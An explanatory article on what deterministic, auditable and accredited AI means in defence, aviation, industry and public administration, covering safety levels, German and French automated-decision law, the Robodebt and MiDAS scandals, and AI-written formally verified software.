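# Deterministic, auditable and accredited AI in defence, aerospace, manufacturing and public administration

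## What deterministic, auditable and accredited mean

Defence ministries, aircraft makers, factory operators and public authorities require software to be deterministic, auditable and accredited when its errors can kill people or deprive them of their income. A deterministic system gives the same output whenever the input, software and configuration are the same. An auditable system leaves records from which an outsider can reconstruct what it did and check it against the rules that applied. An accredited system has official recognition, although civil and military authorities mean different things by the word.

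Engineers know how to build conventional software that meets such demands, though doing so is expensive. Most modern AI has more difficulty meeting them because it consists of probabilistic models. These models assign probabilities to possible outputs, and developers fit their behaviour to data instead of specifying it in written requirements. The models will sometimes be wrong, but so will conventional programs, sensors and clerks, and no buyer can insist on a system that never errs. These organisations object specifically to uncontrolled errors, meaning those that have no known bound, that nobody detects in time and that nothing contains.

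### An uncontrolled error in four settings

ACAS X is a family of airborne systems that advise a pilot to climb, descend or turn when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table that is too big for the aircraft. Even a table for horizontal advisories, cut down about 180-fold, exceeds 2 GB, while the latest variants of one flight management computer have 512 MB of memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) uses simplified open-source versions of the system to study replacing most of the table with small neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. A wrong advisory could turn the pilot towards the other aircraft. That error is uncontrolled if nobody knows in which encounters the network differs from the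 table, no other component detects the error, and the pilot has no time to question the advice.

In air defence, the corresponding question is whether a radar contact is a friend or an enemy. Computer Weekly's *Thales* reports that Marko Erman, chief scientist of the French defence company Thales, spoke of having one millisecond to react. No operator can check an answer in that time. A misidentification is uncontrolled if the error rate was measured in conditions unlike those of the battle, no independent evidence, such as a transponder reply, can contradict the classification, and a weapon fires on the classification alone.

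A factory robot must stop when a person steps into its reach. Suppose a camera and a trained model detect people, and the model misses a worker kneeling behind a pallet. If a second sensor of a different kind stops the arm, the miss is a fault to log and repair. The error is uncontrolled if there is no second sensor and no estimate of how often the model misses people in that posture.

Errors in public administration develop more slowly, so they can spread further. If a model wrongly scores a benefit claim as probable fraud and the authority refuses it, the same mistake can recur in thousands of files before anyone sees a pattern. The error is uncontrolled if the authority has never measured how often it refuses eligible people, the letter gives no reason that the claimant could contest, and payments stop before an official or a court has looked at the file.

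### Repeatable, on time, traceable, correct

People who ask for "deterministic" AI often want repeatable output, predictable timing, behaviour that follows from written requirements, and correct answers. A system can have some of these without the others.

In the strict sense, a deterministic system always returns the same output for the same input, and a neural network can do this. Once developers freeze a model, so that its weights no longer change in use, running it is a fixed series of multiplications and additions. Monzon Diaz, in *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation*, calls machine-learning algorithms "formally deterministic" for this reason. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, adds in a glossary that a frozen model may be deterministic when it runs on suitable hardware.

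The hardware matters because computers round the result of each operation to a limited number of digits. As a result, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits, and the order of operations depends on the compiler and the processor. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, measured the effect on two networks for helicopters, one estimating the aircraft's weight and the other the loads on it. When they moved each network from the software that had trained it to a processor for embedded systems, the outputs shifted by at most 0.0000007. The outputs were not bitwise identical (equal in every stored bit), but the shift was far below the designers' tolerances of 0.008 for the weight and 0.015 for the loads. When the team cut the numerical precision to 12-bit integers, the differences grew to about 0.02 and 0.03,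 exceeding both tolerances. The compiler, the processor and the number format therefore all belong to the "configuration" that has to stay the same, although these differences between machines are not evidence that either machine varied from one run to the next.

Predictable timing is a separate matter. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, calls for limits on the worst-case execution time and on how much that time varies. Its example of a poor fit is a recurrent network with a variable number of outputs, used in a function with a hard deadline. Such a network might give the same correct answer every time but give it too late. In Erman's example, an identification after two milliseconds is worthless however good it is.

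Certifiers of aircraft software have traditionally relied on traceability to requirements. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), their main standard, DO-178C, requires developers of the most critical software to link every system requirement through two layers of software requirements to the source code and tests, and to link every piece of code back to the requirements. Code that serves no requirement counts against the applicant even if it works. A trained network has nothing to link in this way. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that humans cannot read meaning from the weights, and that a familiar test of thoroughness also fails. Software testers normally check that their tests have exercised every part of the program, but every input exercises all the neurons of a network to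 some degree, so a single test case can score 100%.

Finally, a repeatable system can still be wrong. Each horizontal-avoidance network in the study by Christensen and colleagues covers a grid of 53,792 situations. A network that matches the original table in 97% of them is wrong in about 1,600, and it will be wrong there in the same way on every flight. That consistency at least lets engineers find the errors. The team ran the networks on every point of the grid, listed the failures, and stored the right advisory for each in a small table that corrects the network. The corrected network agrees with the original table everywhere on the grid, which is what "correct" means here. This works because the task came with a complete list of correct answers, but nobody has such a list for camera images of people or for benefit claims.

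### Random output and a statistical link to requirements

EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, has a working group on AI. The group's page, *WG-114*, describes AI as technology that, "unlike other avionics software, has fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Read literally, this description does not fit the models covered by the group's draft standard, ED-324, which has a target date of 31 December 2026. According to Valot and colleagues, the draft addresses models trained offline. Such models need not make random choices in flight.

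The phrase makes more sense as a description of how the behaviour came about. A programmer writes instructions that follow from a requirement, and a reviewer can check that they do. A developer who trains a network collects examples, adjusts the weights until the network scores well on them, and then measures how often it is right on examples held back for testing. The frozen network will always give the same answer for the same image, but there is only a probability that its answer for a new image will satisfy the requirement. Zietsman quotes the EASA and Daedalean work on this point: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

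That statement is precise, but Zietsman's further claim, that a neural network trained on data breaks the assumption that the same input produces the same output, is not always true. A frozen network with no random step, running on fixed hardware, can still satisfy that assumption. Aerospace Technology Institute and Capgemini's *AI for Aerospace* (2026) similarly calls many modern AI systems "probabilistic rather than deterministic" and warns that outputs may vary from run to run. That warning is fair for chatbots as people usually run them, but misleading for a frozen image classifier.

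Sources also disagree about how far a trained model's behaviour can be foreseen. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable", because similar inputs get consistent responses. Monzon Diaz considers the output for a new input unpredictable in advance, and notes that a small change in the input can produce a significantly different output, especially in classification. Both can be right, because the share of errors is fairly stable over many inputs drawn from the same conditions as the training data, but it is little help in predicting the output for one particular input near the boundary between two classes, such as the kneeling worker.

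The distinction matters to buyers because the two problems need very different remedies. Removing random variation mostly requires adjusting settings and controlling hardware and software. Strengthening a statistical link requires representative data, testing, and a safeguard for cases the tests missed. A buyer who specifies only determinism gets only the removal of random variation.

### How a language model chooses a word

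Language models, the technology behind chatbots, do normally contain a deliberate random step. The model reads the text so far and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *zᵢ*, its probability is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

where the sum runs over all the tokens and *T* is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole procedure for the next one.

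A model completing a recommendation on a benefit claim might have only three candidate tokens: "refuse" with a score of 2, "approve" with 1 and "refer" with 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so an authority that ran the identical file a hundred times would get roughly 67 refusals and 24 approvals. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "refuse" rises to 87%. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the token with the highest score, and the claimant gets "refuse" every time.

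The model's judgement has not improved. Its scores are unchanged, so if the claimant was entitled to the money, an error that used to occur in two runs out of three now occurs in all of them. Temperature zero also does not quite guarantee repeatable text, because on a shared server the scores can shift slightly with the other requests being processed. Sampling, however, can be repeatable. Computers usually draw "random" numbers from a formula with a starting value, the seed, so an operator who records the seed and keeps everything else fixed can replay the same draws.

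### Three levels of audit

An auditor reviewing the refused claim can ask what happened, whether the authority can make it happen again, and why it happened. Each question needs different evidence. In the annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), the definition of traceability roughly fits the first question, those of repeatability and reproducibility fit the second, and that of explainability fits the third.

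Auditors need logs to establish what happened. The European Defence Agency defines traceability as the ability to track system data and events from development through to decommissioning. This is looser than traceability in DO-178C, which links requirements to code. For the benefit claim, the log would have to hold the data the model received, its version and settings, its output, and what the official then did. EASA, in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, wants recordings to monitor safety continuously and to support accident investigations. A good log can serve both purposes even when nobody understands how the model works.

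Whether a result can be obtained again depends on determinism, but the terms for this have different meanings. The agency's definition of repeatability, taken from the science of measurement, is how closely repeated measurements agree when the operator, place and equipment stay the same. Its definition of reproducibility concerns rebuilding the model from the same inputs by the same engineering process, and allows "exactly the same or similar results". An auditor usually wants something between the two, which is to feed one recorded case into the archived model and get the recorded output. The word "reproducible" in a contract is ambiguous unless the contract defines which of these is meant.

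Why it happened is the hardest of the three questions to answer, partly because people want different answers. EASA defines explainability as the capability to give a human understandable, reliable and relevant information, at the right level of detail and at the right time, on how an application produces its results. It distinguishes the detailed view of the model's inner function that developers, certifiers and accident investigators need from the information a pilot or controller can use during operations. The refused claimant needs a legally recognised reason. A perfect replay proves that the model output "refuse" and would do so again, but it provides none of these explanations.

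### Certification and the two senses of accreditation

Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Its value depends on those requirements and on who makes the statement, and accreditation concerns the body that makes it.

In civil use, accreditation is recognition that a body is competent to test or certify. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or DAkkS in Germany, examines product certification bodies, usually against the international standard ISO/IEC 17065, and testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025. An accredited certification body then assesses a manufacturer's product against the relevant standard and issues the certificate. The product itself is not accredited, so a vendor who advertises an "accredited AI system" can mean at most that an accredited body has certified it. A careful buyer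 will ask which standard was used and whether the body's accreditation covers that kind of work.

In military use, a system is accredited when an official with the necessary authority decides that it is acceptable for a stated purpose. The American military, for instance, requires a simulation to be accredited before anyone relies on it for a given use, and accreditation for training pilots would not cover planning a strike. The official considers technical evidence, including certificates, but also accepts whatever risk remains. Certificates are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a commander to accept a system.

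Aviation follows neither pattern exactly, because regulators such as EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration certify aircraft designs themselves. Product law has its own arrangements, called conformity assessment.

### Assurance levels and their target failure rates

Certifiers demand more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Aviation grades the rigour required by design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A to E. Engineers first assess how severe the worst effect of a failure would be. For large aeroplanes, that severity determines both a target probability for the failure and the level of rigour for the software involved.

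| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Target probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | below 10⁻⁹ |
| B | Hazardous | below 10⁻⁷ |
| C | Major | below 10⁻⁵ |
| D | Minor | below 10⁻³ |
| E | No safety effect | none |

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The figure applies to the failure of the aircraft function as a whole. DO-178C sets no failure rate for the software itself, because software does not wear out. A bug is present from the first day and causes an error whenever an input triggers it. Instead, the software's level determines how much work the developer must do and document, from 26 objectives at level D to 71 at level A.

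Industry uses the safety integrity level (SIL) from the standard IEC 61508 to rate safety functions, such as stopping a robot. SIL 4 is the most demanding level. The target for each level depends on whether the function operates constantly or frequently, or only rarely.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Probability of failure when needed (rare use) |
|---|---|---|
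| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Here too the numbers cover random hardware failures, and the standard controls software errors through prescribed development methods. A learned model fits neither part well, because its errors are not hardware failures and the prescribed methods assume that someone wrote the behaviour down. EASA will therefore accept no learned components at levels A or B at first.

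### Five views on how to obtain the three properties

Engineers, regulators and officials have proposed very different ways out, and the proposals differ mainly in where they allow a learned model to sit:

- Keep learned models out of the decision, and let fixed rules that people have written and reviewed make it.
- Let AI write the program, check the program as one would check any other, and run it with no AI inside.
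- Freeze the trained model and certify it as a finished component, with evidence about its data, its training and its performance within stated operating conditions.
- Surround the model with simple fixed checks that can override it, an approach known as runtime assurance, which the European Defence Agency recommends that defence organisations use more.
- Measure how often the system errs, and let a named official decide whether that rate is acceptable for the purpose and answer for the result.

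## The case for fixed rules and no learned model in the decision

People who would keep learned models out of consequential decisions accept that fixed rules will contain errors, but they argue that reviewers can more easily find those errors beforehand and prove them afterwards.

Suppose a rule stops a robot arm if someone breaks a light beam, if a gate is open or if the arm exceeds its speed limit. Three yes-or-no conditions give 2³ = 8 combinations, and a tester can try them all in an afternoon. Twenty conditions give about a million, which a computer can work through. If a rule contains a numerical threshold, the tester tries values just below, at and just above it. Nothing unusual should happen between thresholds, because the program has no branch there.

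A written rule also helps lawyers, who can compare it with the statute and show that it is wrong without knowing how many cases went wrong. It helps with equal treatment too, though less than it may seem, because a frozen model also gives identical files the same result. Real files are never quite identical, however, and a model may react to a detail that ought not to matter. A written rule prevents this, because a fact that is not in the rule cannot affect the outcome. German authorities mainly use deterministic algorithms in their decisions. In *Germany*, a survey of the country's law on automated administration, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) credit these algorithms with traceable steps and predictable results.

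### How a safety controller stops a machine

Factories provide the best evidence for this view. A robot's emergency stop usually depends on a safety controller, an industrial computer built to stop machines. A light curtain, which is a row of beams across the entrance to the robot's cell, sends two separate signals to the controller. Two processors in the controller each check whether the arm may move, and each operates its own switch in the arm's power supply. The switches are wired in series, so current flows only while both processors allow it. The arm stops if either processor detects a broken beam, the processors disagree, a cable breaks or the controller loses power. Engineers call this the safe state, and they design the circuit so that almost any fault leads to it.

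Doubling the channels helps less than simple arithmetic suggests, because heat or a wiring mistake can disable both at once. If each channel failed to react once in 1,000 demands and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands. If 5% of failures disabled both channels, that rate would rise to about 50 in a million. Draft guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2025) covers such common causes alongside the choice of redundancy. A programming mistake also affects both channels if their processors run the same program.

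The controller repeats a fixed loop, the scan cycle, in which it reads all the inputs, runs the whole program and sets all the outputs. If each cycle takes 10 milliseconds, the controller reacts within 20, because a signal that just misses one reading is read at the start of the next cycle and changes the output at the end of it. Suppose the light curtain and switches add 30 milliseconds and the arm takes another 200 to stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed designers assume under ISO 13855, covers 40 centimetres in those 250 milliseconds. The designer therefore mounts the curtain at least that far from the danger, plus an allowance for a person reaching through it. If a cycle overruns, a separate timer cuts the power.

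Engineers know every quantity in this calculation before anyone enters the cell. However, the method depends on the machine having a safe state. Stopping a robot usually makes it harmless, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

### What IEC 61508 allows

IEC 61508, the standard that defines the safety integrity levels (SILs), discourages but does not ban AI in safety functions. The software part of the current edition, the second, from 2010, lists AI for "fault correction" as a possible design technique. It makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, where a developer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice to the assessor. The entry covers AI that corrects faults in a running system, not a trained model that detects people. The bigger obstacle for such a model is that the standard's other methods depend on the system's behaviour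 being written down.

The next edition of IEC 61508 will probably be more permissive. The 61508 Association, an industry group that helps to revise the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected date on its *Standards Development* page. The draft sorts AI into technology classes like those in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Developers can build and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, which developers can identify, while class III covers technology for which they cannot identify sufficient methods. According to the draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard will apply to class I, and to class II only in combination with a further document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft has few AI requirements of its own and, according to IEC's foreword, mostly refers readers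 to external guidance.

If this text remains, a manufacturer will no longer be able to cite IEC 61508 as the reason for excluding all learned models and will have to justify the exclusion on engineering grounds. That is easy for a light curtain, because a learned model would add nothing.

### Limits on automatic decisions in German and French law

German law limits full automation by the kind of decision, whatever technology is used. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, reproduced by Lexmea), added in 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. An official has discretion when the law leaves open what to do once the facts are clear, for example whether to close a restaurant or only warn its owner. A margin of appreciation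 exists where courts largely defer to the official's assessment, as they do when an exam is marked.

Few decisions have qualified for full automation so far. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. Germany's separate codes for tax and social benefits are looser, allowing full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Bavaria's 2022 law drops the restrictions of section 35a. Authorities there must instead check their algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and offer people advice and a hearing by non-digital means.

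Section 35a is weaker than supporters of fixed rules might like in two ways. First, a decision can involve no discretion and still be impossible to program. In legal theory, the question of whether there is an "overriding public interest" has one right answer that a court can review, but no algorithm can derive it. Some scholars would therefore exclude such decisions from full automation too, but the section's legislative history does not support them. Second, the section covers only full automation, so a learned model may still recommend a decision that an official then signs. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials tend to accept such recommendations uncritically. The European Court of Justice took this risk seriously in a case about credit scores, treating the scores as automated decisions where banks relied heavily on them in refusing loans.

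The French Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) came closer to a rule about the technology itself. In May 2018, senators asked it to review a data protection law that allowed authorities to take individual decisions by algorithm alone. In its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the Council upheld this part of the law, noting that the authority had to define the rules and criteria in advance. The authority also had to disclose the algorithm's main characteristics on request and, if the person appealed, decide again without relying on the algorithm alone. The Council added the condition that the authority must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled the case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation therefore cannot be the sole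 basis of an individual decision.

A model that keeps learning from new claims without anyone approving the changes clearly falls under this ban. The ban does not directly apply to a frozen model, because it does not change, but an authority that used one would still have to give the claimant that explanation.

### Robodebt: a fixed rule that was wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong without a learned model. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid social security benefits. By law, a person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, which they reported every two weeks. The tax office held only what employers had reported for longer periods, often a whole year. The program divided the tax office's figure evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two differed, it sent a letter asking for an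 explanation. If the person did not reply, or could not produce enough evidence, the program treated the average as their true income and raised a debt.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and the authority deducts 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims nothing. She then loses her job, and from January to June she truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year.

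| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income assumed by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due according to the program | no claim | A$100 |

The alleged debt is

13 × 0.5 × (26,000/26 − 200) = A$5,200

and the 10% penalty that the scheme often added brings it to A$5,720. She owes nothing. Had she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and reported none of it, the same formula would have been right for those 13 fortnights. The method works for people with steady wages, who are not the people most likely to need benefits. It also suited students badly, as the Royal Commission's expert on averaging pointed out in The Conversation, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

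Before Robodebt, officials had used averaging in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement, and had contacted employers when they needed evidence. They had reviewed about 20,000 files for each tax year. Robodebt applied the method to 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, with as little human involvement as possible, and left recipients to find payslips up to five years old. These details come from the Royal Commission's findings, reprinted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department went ahead even though, the commission found, the results of a pilot had implied that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

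The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Some people killed themselves after receiving a demand, and the judge referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Ministers had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

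Some of the errors were ordinary software and data faults. A whistleblower from the benefits agency said the system counted some income twice because it had misidentified an employer. But the averaging error was in the rule itself, so a tester who compared the program with its specification would have passed it, and every rerun would have produced the same unlawful debt.

The German conditions might have helped in Australia. Section 35a requires a legal provision for each kind of automated decision, and the Australian department's own advice was that averaging would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet left averaging out, which avoided the problem. German authorities must also consider facts a person submits that the automatic process would not have picked up. However, German scholars regard a breach of section 35a as a procedural error, which usually makes a decision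 unlawful but not void and may have no consequences.

### MiDAS: rules and faulty data

Michigan had a comparable failure with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS decided without human review whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. Claimants who later sued said it followed a fixed procedure, in which it compared their claims with employers' wage reports, sent a questionnaire if the two conflicted, and recorded fraud if no answer came in time.

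The system flagged 53,633 cases, and the state found 93% of those it first reviewed to be wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That rate covers only the cases reviewed first, although people often quote it for all of them. The state auditor's similar figure of 92% is the share of fraud findings overturned on appeal, and people who appeal are not a random sample. The lowest count dates from February 2017, when the state settled a first lawsuit. By then it had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings, or at least two in five, were false, and it was still checking, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

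Those accused faced penalties of four times the disputed amount, and the state took money from their wages and tax refunds. The auditor found that many could not appeal in time because the agency had not notified them properly, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

The cause is less clear than in Australia. Government Technology reported that officials refused to explain what caused the false accusations and would neither confirm nor deny that data was corrupted during transfer from a 30-year-old mainframe to MiDAS. If it was, reading the rules would not have revealed the problem, because even a sound rule produces mass errors when applied to corrupted records. The agency kept using MiDAS after August 2015 but required a person to verify each finding of fraud.

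### How long the corrections took

Supporters of fixed rules can reply that a learned model's errors would have been harder to identify, and Robodebt offers some good evidence for this. Government lawyers questioned averaging in late 2014, before the scheme existed, by comparing it with the statute. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected it in about 29 cases, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Neither the lawyers nor the tribunal needed error statistics or access to training data. After the government conceded the point in November 2019, it could identify the affected debts by the method used to calculate them. By the time it settled the first class action a year later, it had refunded A$707.9 million, or 94% of what it had collected. With a learned model, officials might have had to reassess every file to find out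 which results were wrong.

The rest of the timeline is much less favourable.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic decisions begin | July 2015 | October 2013 |
| Officials know or should know of the problem | Late 2014 | Before August 2014 |
| Fully automatic decisions end | November 2019 | August 2015 |
| First class-action or lawsuit settlement | November 2020 | February 2017 |
| Later compensation | Approved June 2026, with payments projected until July 2028 | Agreed October 2022, approved January 2024 |

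Australia took more than four years to stop using a rule that its own lawyers had questioned before it was introduced, and the last victims will probably wait until 2028. The 2026 settlement provides A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants. Michigan's US$20 million settlement went to a much smaller share of the victims. It covered only money seized from 9 March 2015 onwards, so about 8,100 of the roughly 40,000 people accused were eligible, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The average was about US$2,500 each before legal fees. STPP (2024), a public policy programme at the University of Michigan, put their wait at nearly nine years.

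Difficulty in understanding the rule contributed little to the delays. In Australia, the government neither followed the tribunal's decisions nor appealed against them, so no court settled the question. Two departments also misled the investigating ombudsman, and the public could not easily follow the tribunal's reasoning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions, and that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts.

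A fixed rule can be kept secret even if people could read and understand it. German tax offices keep secret the criteria by which their software selects returns for manual checks, because tax evaders would otherwise adapt to them. In France, a students' union challenged a law that restricted access to the algorithms universities used to rank applicants. The Constitutional Council let the restriction stand in 2020, but required universities to publish their criteria after each admissions round. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) gives the background to the case, which was about who may see the rule. That question arises whether people or machines wrote the rule.

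The scandals in Australia and Michigan are strong evidence against the claim that fixed rules prevent mass error. A legal mistake written into a program harms everyone the program is applied to, not only the people whose files one clerk handles. The claim that fixed rules make errors easier to diagnose is stronger, provided that someone outside the agency can read the rule and has the power to stop its use. Neither government had such a person at the start.

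### Tasks for which nobody can write the rule

For some decisions, people cannot state the rule at all. A pilot recognises a runway at a glance but could not write down how. A program that looks for the runway through a camera on an approaching aircraft has to work out whether there is one, and where, from the roughly 6.2 million numbers in a colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. A programmer might start with two pale lines that converge towards the horizon, but a motorway also fits that description, and the rule fails when snow covers the markings or low sun glares off wet asphalt. Engineers have written programs of this kind, and they can work well in good conditions, but each exception added to the rules creates a need for more.

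The requirement and a test for it are easy to write, since people can mark the runway in thousands of photographs and compare the program's answers with theirs. But there is no series of steps from pixels to answer that a reviewer could read.

Engineers can sometimes change the task so that a fixed rule is enough. An instrument landing system sends radio signals along the approach path, and a receiver on board compares their strengths to tell whether the aircraft is too far left or right. The robot's light curtain also works by a fixed rule, because it detects whether something has broken a beam instead of whether a person is in the cell. But the curtain also stops the arm for a stray pallet, and it rules out work in which people and robots share the same space. In air defence, a transponder can identify a friendly aircraft that replies, but an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy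 or a friend with a broken transponder. And an aircraft that must land where there is no transmitter, or where someone is jamming the signal, may still have to find the runway in a camera image.

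## The case for letting AI write the program and running it without AI

For many other tasks, people can state the rule, but turning it into dependable software is expensive. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government spent $16 million and more than two years building Direct File, a system that let Americans file their tax returns online. Some engineers would give such work to AI. A language model is probabilistic and might write a different program if asked again, but they accept this because the model finishes its work before anyone relies on the result. The aircraft or the benefits office receives an ordinary program with no AI inside, which other people can check before they use it.

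The argument depends on separating checking from generation. Tan (2026) writes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that a fixed checker can decide whether a piece of work has a stated property, however the work was produced. Tan tried this on part of an aircraft wing. An AI wrote the program that draws the part, and the drawing had to pass 23 fixed checks before it could be used in the stress analysis. It passed them at the first attempt. The calculated stresses looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was fine-grained enough, so engineers had to judge those results themselves.

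### From requirement to compiled program

Suppose a furnace must shut down when any of its temperature sensors gets too hot. The requirement for one small part of the controller, in plain words, is "return the highest reading".

A formal specification states this in logic. For readings *r₁* to *rₙ* and a result *m*, it has two conditions:

*m* ≥ *rᵢ* for every *i*, and *m* = *rⱼ* for some *j*

Both are necessary. The first alone would allow a program that always returns a million degrees.

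The AI then writes code that keeps the first reading, goes through the others, and replaces the kept value whenever it finds a higher one. A test with the readings 5, 3 and 7 shows only that the program works for those three numbers. To cover every possible list, the AI adds a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop: "the kept value is one of the readings checked so far, and none of them is higher."

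A verifier turns this into small logical statements called proof obligations. The invariant must hold after the first reading, each step must preserve it, and it must imply the specification when no readings are left. An automatic solver tries to prove each obligation. If the solver fails, the AI gets the error message, often with a counterexample, and revises the code or the invariant. Dafny and SPARK, programming languages with built-in verifiers, work like this, as does Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. In Lean and Coq, the AI usually writes out the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A bad proof wastes computing time but does no harm as long as the kernel rejects it.

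The proof covers the source code, but the processor runs machine code that a compiler produces from it. A compiler bug could therefore make the program behave in ways the proof rules out. CompCert, a C compiler with its own machine-checked proof, largely removes this risk for C programs. Developers who don't use CompCert have to test the compiled program on the hardware it will run on.

| Step | Can AI do it? | What checks the result |
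|---|---|---|
| Requirement | It can help with drafting | People who know the machine or the law |
| Formal specification | Yes | People, who compare it with the requirement |
| Code | Yes | The verifier |
| Proof | Yes | The verifier or kernel |
| Compiled program | An ordinary compiler does it | Tests on the hardware, or a proof about the compiler |

### How well AI writes verified software

The most practical demonstration so far is in SPARK, a language that makers of high-integrity systems already use. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software, including encryption, secure internet connections and a messaging client. The agents wrote everything except one component, which a person had coded, while Philipp only gave general direction and reviewed the work. The verifier proved all 49,280 proof obligations for the 77,700 lines of code. Supervising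 the agents took about six hours for one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. In this single comparison, the agents reduced human working time by a factor of 40, or about 20 after counting review and preparation.

The verifier proved that the code computes the right function for some basic components, such as the AES cipher. For all the communication protocols and all the schemes meant to resist quantum computers, it proved only that the program cannot crash in certain ways, for example by reading outside its memory, so the program could still compute the wrong thing.

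Other results from 2026 vary enormously, largely because researchers gave the AI different shares of the work.

| Study | What the AI received | What it had to write | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kan, July, in Coq | Definitions and the statements to prove | Proofs | 318 of 318 statements |
| Ye and colleagues, August, in Lean | Specifications | Code and proofs | 27 of 43 projects |
| Vempaty and colleagues, November, in Dafny, translated to Rust | Problems in plain language | Specifications, code and proofs | 7.8% of 6,870 attempts |

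In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of statements of which earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, verifying whole software projects with up to 203 specifications each. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 projects. Nine of the unfinished projects had more than ten specifications still to prove. The unproved specifications in a project typically depended on the same few general facts about it, which the agent had not worked out. The agent had 90 minutes per project, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so current systems could probably finish more than 27. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that several older benchmarks are close to saturation, and generates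 new tasks from 2,045 Rust programs.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figure, for a system that had to start from the problem as a person would describe it. The tasks and time limits in the table differ too much to tell how much of the drop is due to writing specifications, but no verifier can check that step.

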